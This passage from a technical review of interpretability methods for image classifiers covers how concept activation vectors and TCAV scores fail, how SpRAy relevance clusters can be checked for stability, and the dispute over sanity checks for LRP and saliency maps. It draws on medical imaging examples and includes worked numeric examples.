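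The choice of layer probably contributed to this. Storås and colleagues used the last convolutional layer. As Rahman and colleagues explain for ResNet-50, a similar network, the network only averages each channel and computes a weighted sum after this layer, so the gradient of the logit is the same for every image. The sensitivity is therefore also the same, and each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. A polyp score of 1 at this layer comes from the sign of that one sensitivity value, not from agreement among many images. An earlier layer, followed by more nonlinear steps, would avoid this.

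Rahman and colleagues also measured how often TCAV identifies the structure a classifier was trained to recognise. They trained 16 classifiers, each to recognise one of four structures that doctors look for in skin lesions, such as blood vessels or areas of pigment. For each structure, they paired images with and without it, matching them on six other structures so that a classifier could not use those to tell the images apart. TCAV passed the test for a classifier if it ranked the target first among the seven structures, with a significant difference from random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings.

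TCAV passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed for all four vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and for one ResNet-50. Captum's version with default settings failed for all three classifiers the researchers tried it on. They also used an image generator to add each structure to skin images and measured the change in the classifier's output. This method identified the target in all 16 cases. The comparison favours the generator somewhat, because the generator and the 16 classifiers were trained on labels from the same model. When the researchers repeated the generator test with labels from a second model, it passed for all 12 classifiers they could test, but they did not repeat the TCAV test this way.

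Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing to learn about melanoma. Its largest TCAV effect, measured as the difference from random CAVs, was 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use TCAV on a single model. In the middle layers alone, the figure was 65%, so the constant gradient in the last layer explains only part of the problem. They caution that their results apply to the versions of TCAV and the layers they studied. Even so, it is worth running the test on a model with shuffled labels before interpreting a real model's scores.

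### Using a cluster as the concept examples

A SpRAy cluster is a set of images that may share a concept, so it can supply the examples for a CAV. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses CAVs this way to verify that a model is sensitive to the artifacts SpRAy has identified. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), the analyst finds a weakness with SpRAy or concept relevance propagation, labels the affected images, fits a CAV, corrects the model and evaluates it again, repeating these steps until no weaknesses remain.

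For the horse watermark, the positive examples would be the photographs in the watermark cluster, and the comparison set should be horse photographs without the watermark. If the comparison set were random images from other classes, the linear classifier could separate the two sets by whether they contain horses, and the CAV would then mostly represent "horse".

A cluster rarely contains every affected image, and it may include some by mistake. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use the CAV itself to improve the labels. They fit a first CAV $v$ to a small set of flagged images, then give every image in the dataset a bias score:

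$$s(x) = v \cdot f(x)$$

With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), images with the activations (5, 0), (2, 4) and (1, 1) score 3, 4.4 and 1.4. The analyst inspects the images from the highest score down, starting here with the second one, corrects their labels and fits the CAV again. After a few rounds, the analyst has a larger and cleaner set of examples without inspecting the whole dataset.

The bias score can also help locate the artifact. Pahde and colleagues multiply each activation by the corresponding entry of the CAV and pass the products back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. For the second image, the products are 1.2 and 3.2, which add up to its bias score of 4.4. The resulting heatmap highlights the pixels that produced the score, such as a ruler next to a mole or a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. It can't outline an artifact that covers the whole image, such as a slight colour shift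 between scanners. Pahde and colleagues applied the full procedure to four medical tasks, on skin lesions, the digestive tract, chest X-rays and ECGs. They also describe pattern-based CAVs, which are meant to be less sensitive to distracting features in the examples.

Lee and colleagues combined the methods in the opposite order, using TCAV to choose a layer and then clustering its activations. Six of the nine abnormalities had their highest TCAV scores in the first block of the ECG model, so they applied k-means to that block's activations and found five clusters among the patients the model had flagged. In one cluster of 16 patients, abnormal Q waves were common in the leads over the front of the heart, while another cluster of 13 had a fast heart rate and frequent atrial fibrillation. These groups make medical sense, but the reason for choosing the block is weak, because a higher TCAV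 score means that the output responds more consistently to the concept at that block, not that the block represents the concept better.

The main risk in building a CAV from a cluster is circularity, which one of Rahman and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They trained a classifier to distinguish images with high and low scores for "blue-whitish veil", a hazy area on some skin lesions. The scores came from another model and were close to zero for nearly all images. As a result, the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The classifier apparently learned to recognise the vessels, since adding them with the image generator raised its output by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil. The generator produced veils poorly, so the 1.2 may be too low.

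TCAV nevertheless ranked the veil first in six of the eight settings. Rahman and colleagues had chosen the concept examples using the same scores as the training labels, so these examples probably contained the extra blood vessels too. A SpRAy cluster can cause the same problem. If most of the photographs in a watermark cluster are also in portrait format, the CAV may partly represent the format, and a high TCAV score would seem to confirm that the model relies on the watermark. An analyst can reduce this risk by adding the watermark to ordinary photographs and using the edited and original versions as the two sets of examples, which then differ only in the watermark.

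## How concept activation vectors go wrong and how to detect it

A linear classifier can separate images of stripes from other images perfectly and still give a CAV that doesn't point towards stripes. The significance test won't detect this, because it tests whether the TCAV score is consistent, and a wrong direction can produce very consistent scores. So an analyst has to check the vector and the examples used to train it.

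### Separating the examples is not the same as finding the concept

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to a concept $c$ and to an unrelated feature $d$, such as brightness, while the second responds only to $d$:

$$a_1 = c + d \qquad a_2 = d$$

The concept is either present (1) or absent (0), and $d$ varies independently of it. The table shows four images.

| Image | $c$ | $d$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 - a_2$ |
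|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first neuron can't separate the images by itself, because it is more active for image 3, which lacks the concept, than for image 2, which has it. Subtracting the second neuron's activation removes the brightness $d$ and separates the images perfectly, so the classifier learns the direction (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image changes only the first neuron, so the concept's direction is (1, 0).

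Now suppose the rest of the network uses only $a_2$. The concept can't affect the output, yet the gradient is (0, 1) for every image. The sensitivity along (1, −1) is therefore always −1, or −0.71 after scaling the CAV to length 1. The TCAV score is 0 in every run, and an analyst would conclude that the concept counts strongly against the class. Replacing the derivative with a larger step doesn't help. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) measures a concept's effect by shifting the activations along its direction, but it takes that direction from the weights of a logistic regression, so it would give the same wrong result here.

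Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose pattern-based CAVs as a repair. The usual method predicts the concept from the activations. Theirs reverses this and measures how much each activation changes with the concept:

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, c)}{\operatorname{var}(c)}$$

In the example, the concept raises $a_1$ by 1 on average and leaves $a_2$ unchanged, so $v$ is (1, 0). The network that reads only $a_2$ then has a sensitivity of 0, as it should. When the concept is either present or absent, the formula reduces to the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the comparison examples.

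Classifier weights also depend on the scale of each neuron, which is unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept raises two neurons by 1 each and the classifier gives both a weight of 1. If we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10, the concept's direction becomes (10, 1), but an unpenalised logistic regression compensates by changing the weights to (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is only 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The pattern-based CAV scales with the activations and stays correct. Pahde and colleagues note that rescaling the activations before training would address this problem, but that people often skip this step.

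If an analyst can add the concept to images, they can test a CAV by comparing it with the change in activations that the edit causes. Pahde and colleagues did this for VGG-16 networks on three datasets: skin lesions with an inserted timestamp, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and synthetic birds with exchangeable parts. In every dataset, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction of change than the classifier weights were at all 13 convolutional layers, although the classifier weights separated the examples better. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore not evidence that a CAV points in the right direction.

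Where editing is impractical, the analyst can check what the neurons with the largest CAV entries respond to. For the timestamp, these neurons responded to timestamps in the pattern-based CAV, but several of those in the classifier's CAV responded to other things.

The researchers also used the synthetic birds to test TCAV scores. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and all other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier did not. For ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum distance. That may mean little, because the researchers used the last convolutional layer, where every CAV may score exactly 0 or 1. The measure also ignores whether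 a score is above or below 0.5, so a CAV pointing the wrong way could still reach the maximum.

Pattern-based CAVs also have a weakness: they include anything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If $d$ were 1 higher in images with the concept, the pattern-based CAV would be (2, 1), while the classifier would still give (1, −1). Neither is the concept's direction. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. They also recommend classifier weights for deciding whether an image contains a concept, because that task depends on separating the two sets.

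Agreement between different kinds of CAV may not independently confirm a result. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) proves that FastCAV, a quicker way of computing CAVs, always gives the same direction as the pattern-based CAV and differs only in length. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction if the penalty is strong and the two sets are equal in size. To check whether a result depends on the method, an analyst should compare a pattern-based CAV with the weights of a lightly penalised classifier.

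### The examples decide what the vector means

Training CAVs for the same concept on the same network can produce nearly unrelated vectors if the example images come from different datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for 32 concepts on a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with photographs from Pascal. The concept classifiers worked well on both datasets, with a mean AUC of about 0.9, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

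Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from the different contents of the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the disagreement may instead come from the classifier weights, which would cancel different unrelated features in each dataset. Comparing pattern-based CAVs from the two datasets would help distinguish these causes.

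The problem also affects labels for individual neurons. When the researchers labeled 123 of the network's neurons using ADE20k and then Pascal, 60 neurons got very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers recommend taking concept examples from data that resembles the network's training data. Repeating the test with a second source of examples and reporting both scores is also worthwhile.

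They also recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, because a network is unlikely to recognise a class by first recognising something harder. In one of their experiments, the explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The advice is sensible, but a network may respond to a rough version of a concept that a linear classifier can't detect reliably.

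In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how the comparison set can distort a CAV. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin images for comparison, the classifiers used to build the CAVs were right 50–65% of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Despite this higher accuracy, CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others.

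Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because opposite concepts shared a comparison set. For example, suppose each CAV is the concept's mean activation minus that of the comparison set. If the means are (1, 0) for regular vessels, (−1, 0) for irregular vessels and (0, −3) for a comparison set of images without visible vessels, the two CAVs are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Both mostly represent the presence of vessels rather than whether they are regular or irregular. A relative CAV, trained on regular against irregular vessels, would represent that difference.

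Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked plausible. Irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, many scores agreed across layers, and the results looked much the same with either comparison set. This is a strong argument for checking accuracy and similarities before looking at the scores, since people are less inclined to check once they have seen plausible scores.

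### Concepts that the network associates with each other

A CAV for red may also represent triangles if the network has learned to associate the two. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it with Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes in which they control how colour, shape and texture combine. They trained three networks on different versions of the data: one in which all combinations were equally likely, one in which only triangles could be red, and one in which red and triangles always occurred together. The similarity between the CAVs for red and triangle rose from each network to the next, and in the last it was almost as high as the similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

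The association changed the TCAV scores too. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in the first network only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers. In the second, red also scored high. The researchers consider this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test data and so probably didn't use colour. But perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need red. Red could still affect the output, because every red shape in this dataset is a triangle, which makes red useful evidence. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the change in the logit would show whether it does.

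Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a CAV for red also meant "not blue" and "not green".

To detect entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and comparing it with what one would expect. They don't offer a way to separate the concepts. Collecting examples in which colour and shape vary independently removes an association that exists only in the examples. But if the network itself represents red and triangles by the same direction, no choice of examples will help, and the analyst can only report a score for the combination.

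### Layers that disagree

An analyst usually wants to know how a network responds to a concept, but a TCAV score describes the response at one layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a CAV in one layer can have exactly the same effect as a CAV in a later layer, for every input. If $f$ stands for the layers in between, this requires

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for all activations $a$. They prove that this is possible only if $f$ is linear, apart from a part that repeats with a period of exactly $v_1$. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. A rectifier, for example, turns a step from 2 to 2.5 into an increase of 0.5, but a step from −1 to −0.5 into no increase at all.

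A concept's score can change sign from one layer to the next. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although the concept classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to raise the output for both "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, while the scores at earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. An analyst who tested only the late layer would have reported that the network associates leopards with stripes.

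To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues define a consistency score. If $p$ is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, then

$$S = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

$S$ is 0.5 when three of four layers are above the average, 0 when the layers split evenly, and 1 when they all agree. The mean $S$ was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so layers agree more often than not. Still, 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower.

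The remedy is to test several layers and report the results for all of them. Choosing the layer with the most accurate classifier doesn't always resolve a disagreement. In the melanoma network, a ruler next to the lesion counted towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, and the classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers. *GCAV* (2025) proposes a global CAV meant to be consistent across layers. A single vector is convenient but could hide a real difference in what the layers represent.

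### Vectors tied to a position

If most of the example images show stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. This can happen when the analyst keeps a convolutional layer's spatial grid, because the CAV then contains a separate vector for each position. Nicolson and colleagues draw the lengths of these vectors as a map. An even map suggests that position doesn't matter, while a bright area shows which part of the grid most influences the TCAV score. The analyst should also look at individual CAVs, because their biases can cancel out in an average.

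In the melanoma network, the map for dark borders was bright mainly at the top, although dark borders can appear on any side. The researchers randomly flipped the example images and retrained the CAVs. The classifiers became more accurate, and the concepts tested this way were significant at more layers, but the map changed only slightly. The network apparently represents borders at the top differently from borders elsewhere. Averaging each channel over the grid would hide this difference.

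An analyst may also want to test for position. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while CAVs for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from random ones.

### Scores that change from run to run

Every run uses different random comparison images, so a score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and confirms this in experiments with images, tables, text and multimodal models.

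The TCAV score often remains variable however precisely the analyst estimates the CAV, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose that of 100 zebra images, 60 have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 have clearly negative ones, and 20 have sensitivities just above zero. A tiny change in the CAV can turn the last 20 negative. If they all switch together, the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A tall peak around zero in a histogram of the sensitivities is a sign of this problem.

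Averaging scores over several runs reduces their variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.02. To get a stable score from a fixed supply of random images, the paper therefore recommends dividing them among many runs of modest size. To get a stable vector, such as one used to correct a model, it recommends putting as many images as possible into each run and using the difference of means, which gave the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time.

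This guidance treats the concept examples as fixed, but another analyst would have chosen different ones. A formula from Schnoor and colleagues for the pattern-based CAV covers both sources of variation:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe how much the activations vary within the concept set and the comparison set, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the sizes of the sets. For a neuron with a variance of 1 in both sets, 30 examples in each give a total of 0.067. With 3,000 comparison images and the same 30 concept examples, the total is still 0.034. Averaging over many runs with the same concept set doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the concept examples, so some runs should use new ones.

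### Concepts that no single direction can separate

A network trained to tell animals apart need not place tigers and zebras on the same side of a line, even though both have stripes. Suppose the mean activations are (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. A pattern-based CAV also fails, because the striped and plain animals both have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference between their means is zero.

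Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the direction with a region of activation space, which can consist of several separate parts. They find it with a support vector classifier that compares a new activation vector $h$ with the stored examples. The idea behind it is a density:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^+) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^-)$$

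The function $\kappa$ is large when two vectors are close together, and $h_n^+$ and $h_n^-$ are the concept and comparison examples. The density is positive where concept examples are more common than comparison examples, so both the tiger corner and the zebra corner belong to the region for stripes.

Comparing classifiers with straight and curved boundaries on held-out examples shows whether the straight boundary is the problem. If both do badly, the layer may not represent the concept at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that concept activation regions, which can have curved boundaries, were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers on handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs, especially in later layers. But a curved boundary isn't always necessary. When they tested whether a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer had learned the five grades doctors use,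 linear classifiers were already 90–100% accurate.

They also replace the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's examples that lie inside the region. To evaluate it, they computed how strongly each score correlates with the share of the class's examples that really contain the concept:

| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
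| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR measures how often the concept appears in a class, while TCAV measures how the output responds to it, so these results don't show that TCAR is better at finding a model's strategies. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a watermark and the network's activations represent watermarks, the TCAR score for "horse" would be about 0.2 even if watermarks had no effect on the output.

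### Deliberately altered examples

Someone can make a model look biased or unbiased by manipulating the concept examples, without changing the model. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes attacks of this kind on TCAV and a related method. In one experiment, the attack removed the measured sensitivity of the class output to stripes at every layer shown. *GCAV* reports an attack on GoogLeNet that raised the score of the dotted concept for "zebra" from 0.52 to 0.96 at one layer. Averaged over layers, the attack raised the ordinary score by 62% and the score from the global CAV, which combines layers, by 43%, so combining layers reduced the attack's effect but didn't prevent it.

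Schnoor and colleagues also show that an attacker can optimise a CAV to push the scores for chosen classes towards 0 or 1. They present this as a worst case and point out that the choice of comparison examples is already rather arbitrary. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* infers from its attacks that ordinary differences between the concept examples and the training data could also distort the scores. The attacks alone don't establish this, but the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal makes it plausible.

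When a model's developer supplies both the scores and the concept examples, an auditor can't rule out manipulation just by recalculating the scores from those examples. Collecting new examples from an independent source is a better check, and it also tests for accidental bias in the original set.

### What to report with a TCAV score

A report of a TCAV score should state:

- where the concept and comparison examples came from, how many there were, and whether a second source gave the same result
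- how the analyst computed the CAV, including any scaling of the activations, and how accurately a classifier separated held-out examples
- the scores at every layer tested, including those that disagree
- the number of runs, what changed between them, and the mean and standard deviation of the scores
- the scores of random concept sets and the number of hypotheses tested
- the size of the sensitivities, and how many were close to zero
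- the cosine similarities with CAVs for related and opposite concepts
- for convolutional layers, whether the CAV depends on position
- whether adding the concept to images, or removing it, changed the output as the score suggests

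## Checking that clusters are stable and match known answers

K-means returns four clusters when an analyst sets it to find four, even if the network has only one strategy. The analyst should therefore check that a cluster isn't an artifact of the method before working out what its members share. Some checks need only the relevance maps and a little computing time. Others require a second network, either with random weights or with a confounder that the analyst planted.

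### Are the groups separate?

A clear eigengap is a good sign, but it describes the neighbour graph, which depends on the analyst's settings. The silhouette measures separation from the distances between maps instead. For each map,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the map clearly belongs where it is, and a negative value means that it is closer to another cluster. Ofek (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, used the silhouette to discard poor results from a benchmark of clusterings of tabular data.

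A decent silhouette doesn't prove that groups exist. Suppose each of six maps is a single number, and the numbers are 1 to 6. K-means with two clusters splits them into 1–3 and 4–6, and the average silhouette is 0.51, although the numbers are evenly spaced. For 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, which do form two groups, the average is 0.87. To check whether a silhouette is higher than data without groups would give, the analyst can generate artificial maps from a single normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the real ones, cluster them in the same way and compare the silhouettes.

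The silhouette is only defined for two or more clusters, so it cannot be used to select a single cluster as the best result. It also penalises long, curved clusters, which are a likely reason for using spectral clustering. A low value is therefore weaker evidence against a SpRAy cluster than against a k-means cluster.

### Do the clusters survive repetition?

A cluster that disappears when the analyst changes the random seed is not worth interpreting. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two clusterings of the same maps agree. It looks at every pair of maps and asks whether the two clusterings put them together:

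$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{12} - n_1 n_2 / N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_1 + n_2) - n_1 n_2 / N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs that share a cluster in the first and second run, and $n_{12}$ is the number that share a cluster in both. The term $n_1 n_2 / N$ is the agreement expected by chance. Identical clusterings have an ARI of 1, and unrelated ones have an ARI of about 0.

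Suppose one run groups six maps as ABC and DEF, and another groups them as AB and CDEF. Of the 15 pairs, 6 share a cluster in the first run, 7 in the second and 4 in both. The ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. This is lower than the share of pairs that the two runs treat the same way (10 of 15), because much of that agreement would occur by chance.

What a low ARI means depends on what the analyst changed:

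| Change between runs | Likely meaning of a low ARI |
|---|---|
| Random seed of the clustering algorithm | The algorithm has several equally good answers |
| Random sample of 80% of the images | A few images hold the clusters together |
| Map size or number of neighbours | The clusters depend on a setting |
| Layer | The layers represent different features |
| Network, retrained from a new seed | The strategy is a peculiarity of one trained network |

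When the runs use different samples, the analyst can compare them only on the images they share. A correct cluster may appear at only some layers. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a network that relied on background brightness, and an intermediate layer separated bright backgrounds from dark ones much better than the penultimate layer did. Keeping only the clusters that appear at every layer would have discarded the correct ones.

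The ARI can also stay high when a rare cluster is lost. Suppose the first run divides 400 maps into clusters of 196, 196 and 8, and the second run merges the 8 into one of the large clusters. The ARI is still 0.96, even though the cluster most likely to contain a confounder has vanished. Following each cluster separately can reveal this loss. This involves finding the cluster's closest match in the other run and dividing the number of images in both clusters by the number in at least one of them. Critical Data's toolkit documentation advises users to investigate small clusters whose heatmaps are very localised. This is sensible, but small clusters also change the most from sample to sample.

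### Reading a t-SNE plot

A t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how large or how different the clusters are. The method adjusts the neighbourhood width around each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This spreads out dense groups and compresses sparse ones. A cluster that covers a large area of the plot may contain very similar maps, and two clusters on opposite sides may be no more different than two neighbouring ones. Counting the members of each cluster and measuring distances between the maps themselves is a better guide.

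The number of visible groups can also be misleading. Delzer and Bender plotted the same spectral embeddings with t-SNE and with UMAP, another method for plotting such data in two dimensions. UMAP usually drew sharper boundaries, but it tended to break the largest group into several pieces, which an analyst could mistake for separate strategies. With t-SNE, the images often formed a continuous band ordered by the strength of the confounder. They got the most reliable results by looking at several plots together, using perplexities from 10 to 70 for t-SNE and 5 to 60 neighbours for UMAP.

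### Do the clusters depend on the network?

Clusters can be stable just because the photographs in each one look alike. To test this, the analyst can cluster the raw images with the same settings, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs, and compare the result with the clusters of relevance maps. A high ARI between the two clusterings suggests that the relevance clusters may only reflect how the photographs look. It doesn't prove this, because a network that recognises aeroplanes by the sky would also produce relevance maps that cluster by the type of sky.

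A stricter control is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, recompute the maps and cluster them again. A network with random weights has learned no strategies, so any cluster that reappears must come from the images, the network's architecture or the rules for computing relevance.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this kind of test for individual maps. They randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method's maps stay the same under these changes, the method cannot explain what a network has learned.

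Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

The results for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar after they randomised several layers, and the outline of a bird in one picture was still visible. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. This matters for SpRAy because the basic LRP rule gives the same result as gradient × input in a network with rectifiers and no biases. An analyst who takes absolute values before clustering may group photographs by their outlines.

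### The dispute over LRP and the network's weights

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested several versions of LRP and found that most produce explanations that barely depend on the later layers. The problem is worst for the rule that counts only positive contributions. Under this rule, every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in shares that are never negative, and repeating this division evens out any differences.

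Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second passes 40% to the first neuron below and 60% to the second. The table shows how relevance moves through three such layers from two opposite starting points.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at neuron 1 | All relevance starts at neuron 2 | Difference at neuron 1 |
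|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

After ten layers the difference would be less than 0.00001, so the final map would be practically the same wherever the relevance started. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such non-negative matrices converges, under mild conditions, to a matrix that always produces the same pattern. Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed on 200% and −100%, the two starting points would give (2, −1) and (−1, 2) after one layer and (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two. The results remain different, but their values grow and have opposite signs, which helps explain why such maps look noisy.

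The later layers distinguish between classes, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't show why the network predicted one class rather than another. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same picture. Across 200 ImageNet images, the affected methods gave nearly the same map for the correct class and for a random one.

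The basic LRP rule did not have this problem. A common compromise uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers at the end of the network and a rule that favours positive contributions for the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps from this compromise changed, but mostly in how bright each region was, not in the details within it. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the compromise did not solve the problem.

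Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank explanation methods. Several of them developed LRP and SpRAy, so they have a stake in the question, but so does Adebayo's co-author Been Kim, who introduced TCAV.

One of their objections is to SSIM, the similarity measure used in both earlier papers, which compares the averages, variation and covariance of small patches. Two maps of independent noise have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that outputs pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they may do well in the test partly for that reason, regardless of the weights.

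Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Large activations also tend to remain influential after randomisation. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, their formula gives only about a 3% probability that the small ones outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones under random weights. Skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated.

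They also compared the methods by blurring the 30 highest-rated patches in each map and measuring how much the class score fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This reverses the ranking from the randomisation test.

These objections to the randomisation test are convincing, but they don't refute the findings of Sixt and colleagues. Comparing maps for different classes involves no random weights, and the lower layers can explain why two such maps share some blank areas, but not why they are almost identical. The blurring experiment doesn't refute the findings either, because most ImageNet pictures show one main object, and a map that finds it will do well even if it would highlight the same pixels for every class.

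Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a network's behaviour should change its explanations, but they recommend using the test only to check whether there is any effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as a common risk of modified backpropagation rules, with guided backpropagation as its example. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) repeats the finding that the maps these rules produce can stay nearly the same when the network's weights are randomised, but notes that the methods have detected spurious correlations. It proposes that the maps show which input information the network used, rather than how much each pixel counted.

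In practice, SpRAy may find a cluster of images in which the network detects a watermark but doesn't use it. An analyst can reduce this risk by avoiding the positive-only rule in long chains of layers and by keeping the signs of the relevance scores. Computing maps for a second class from the same images also helps. If they match the maps for the first class, the clusters can't show how the network tells the two classes apart. Clustering relevance from a late hidden layer should also help, because the relevance has passed through fewer layers.

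### Planting a confounder

Randomisation can show that a map depends on the network, but showing that the map is correct requires a network whose strategy is known. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, created images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the original sanity check, so the result depends on the task as well as the method.

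The same idea works for clusters:

1. Choose a confounder similar in size, visibility and frequency to the ones that might occur in the real data.
2. Add it to some of the images, and record which images they are and where it is.
3. Train a network on these images.
4. Test the network on images in which the confounder points to the wrong class, to confirm that it relies on the confounder.
5. Run the clustering without using the record.
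6. Measure how much of the relevance falls on the confounder, and how well the clusters match the recorded images.

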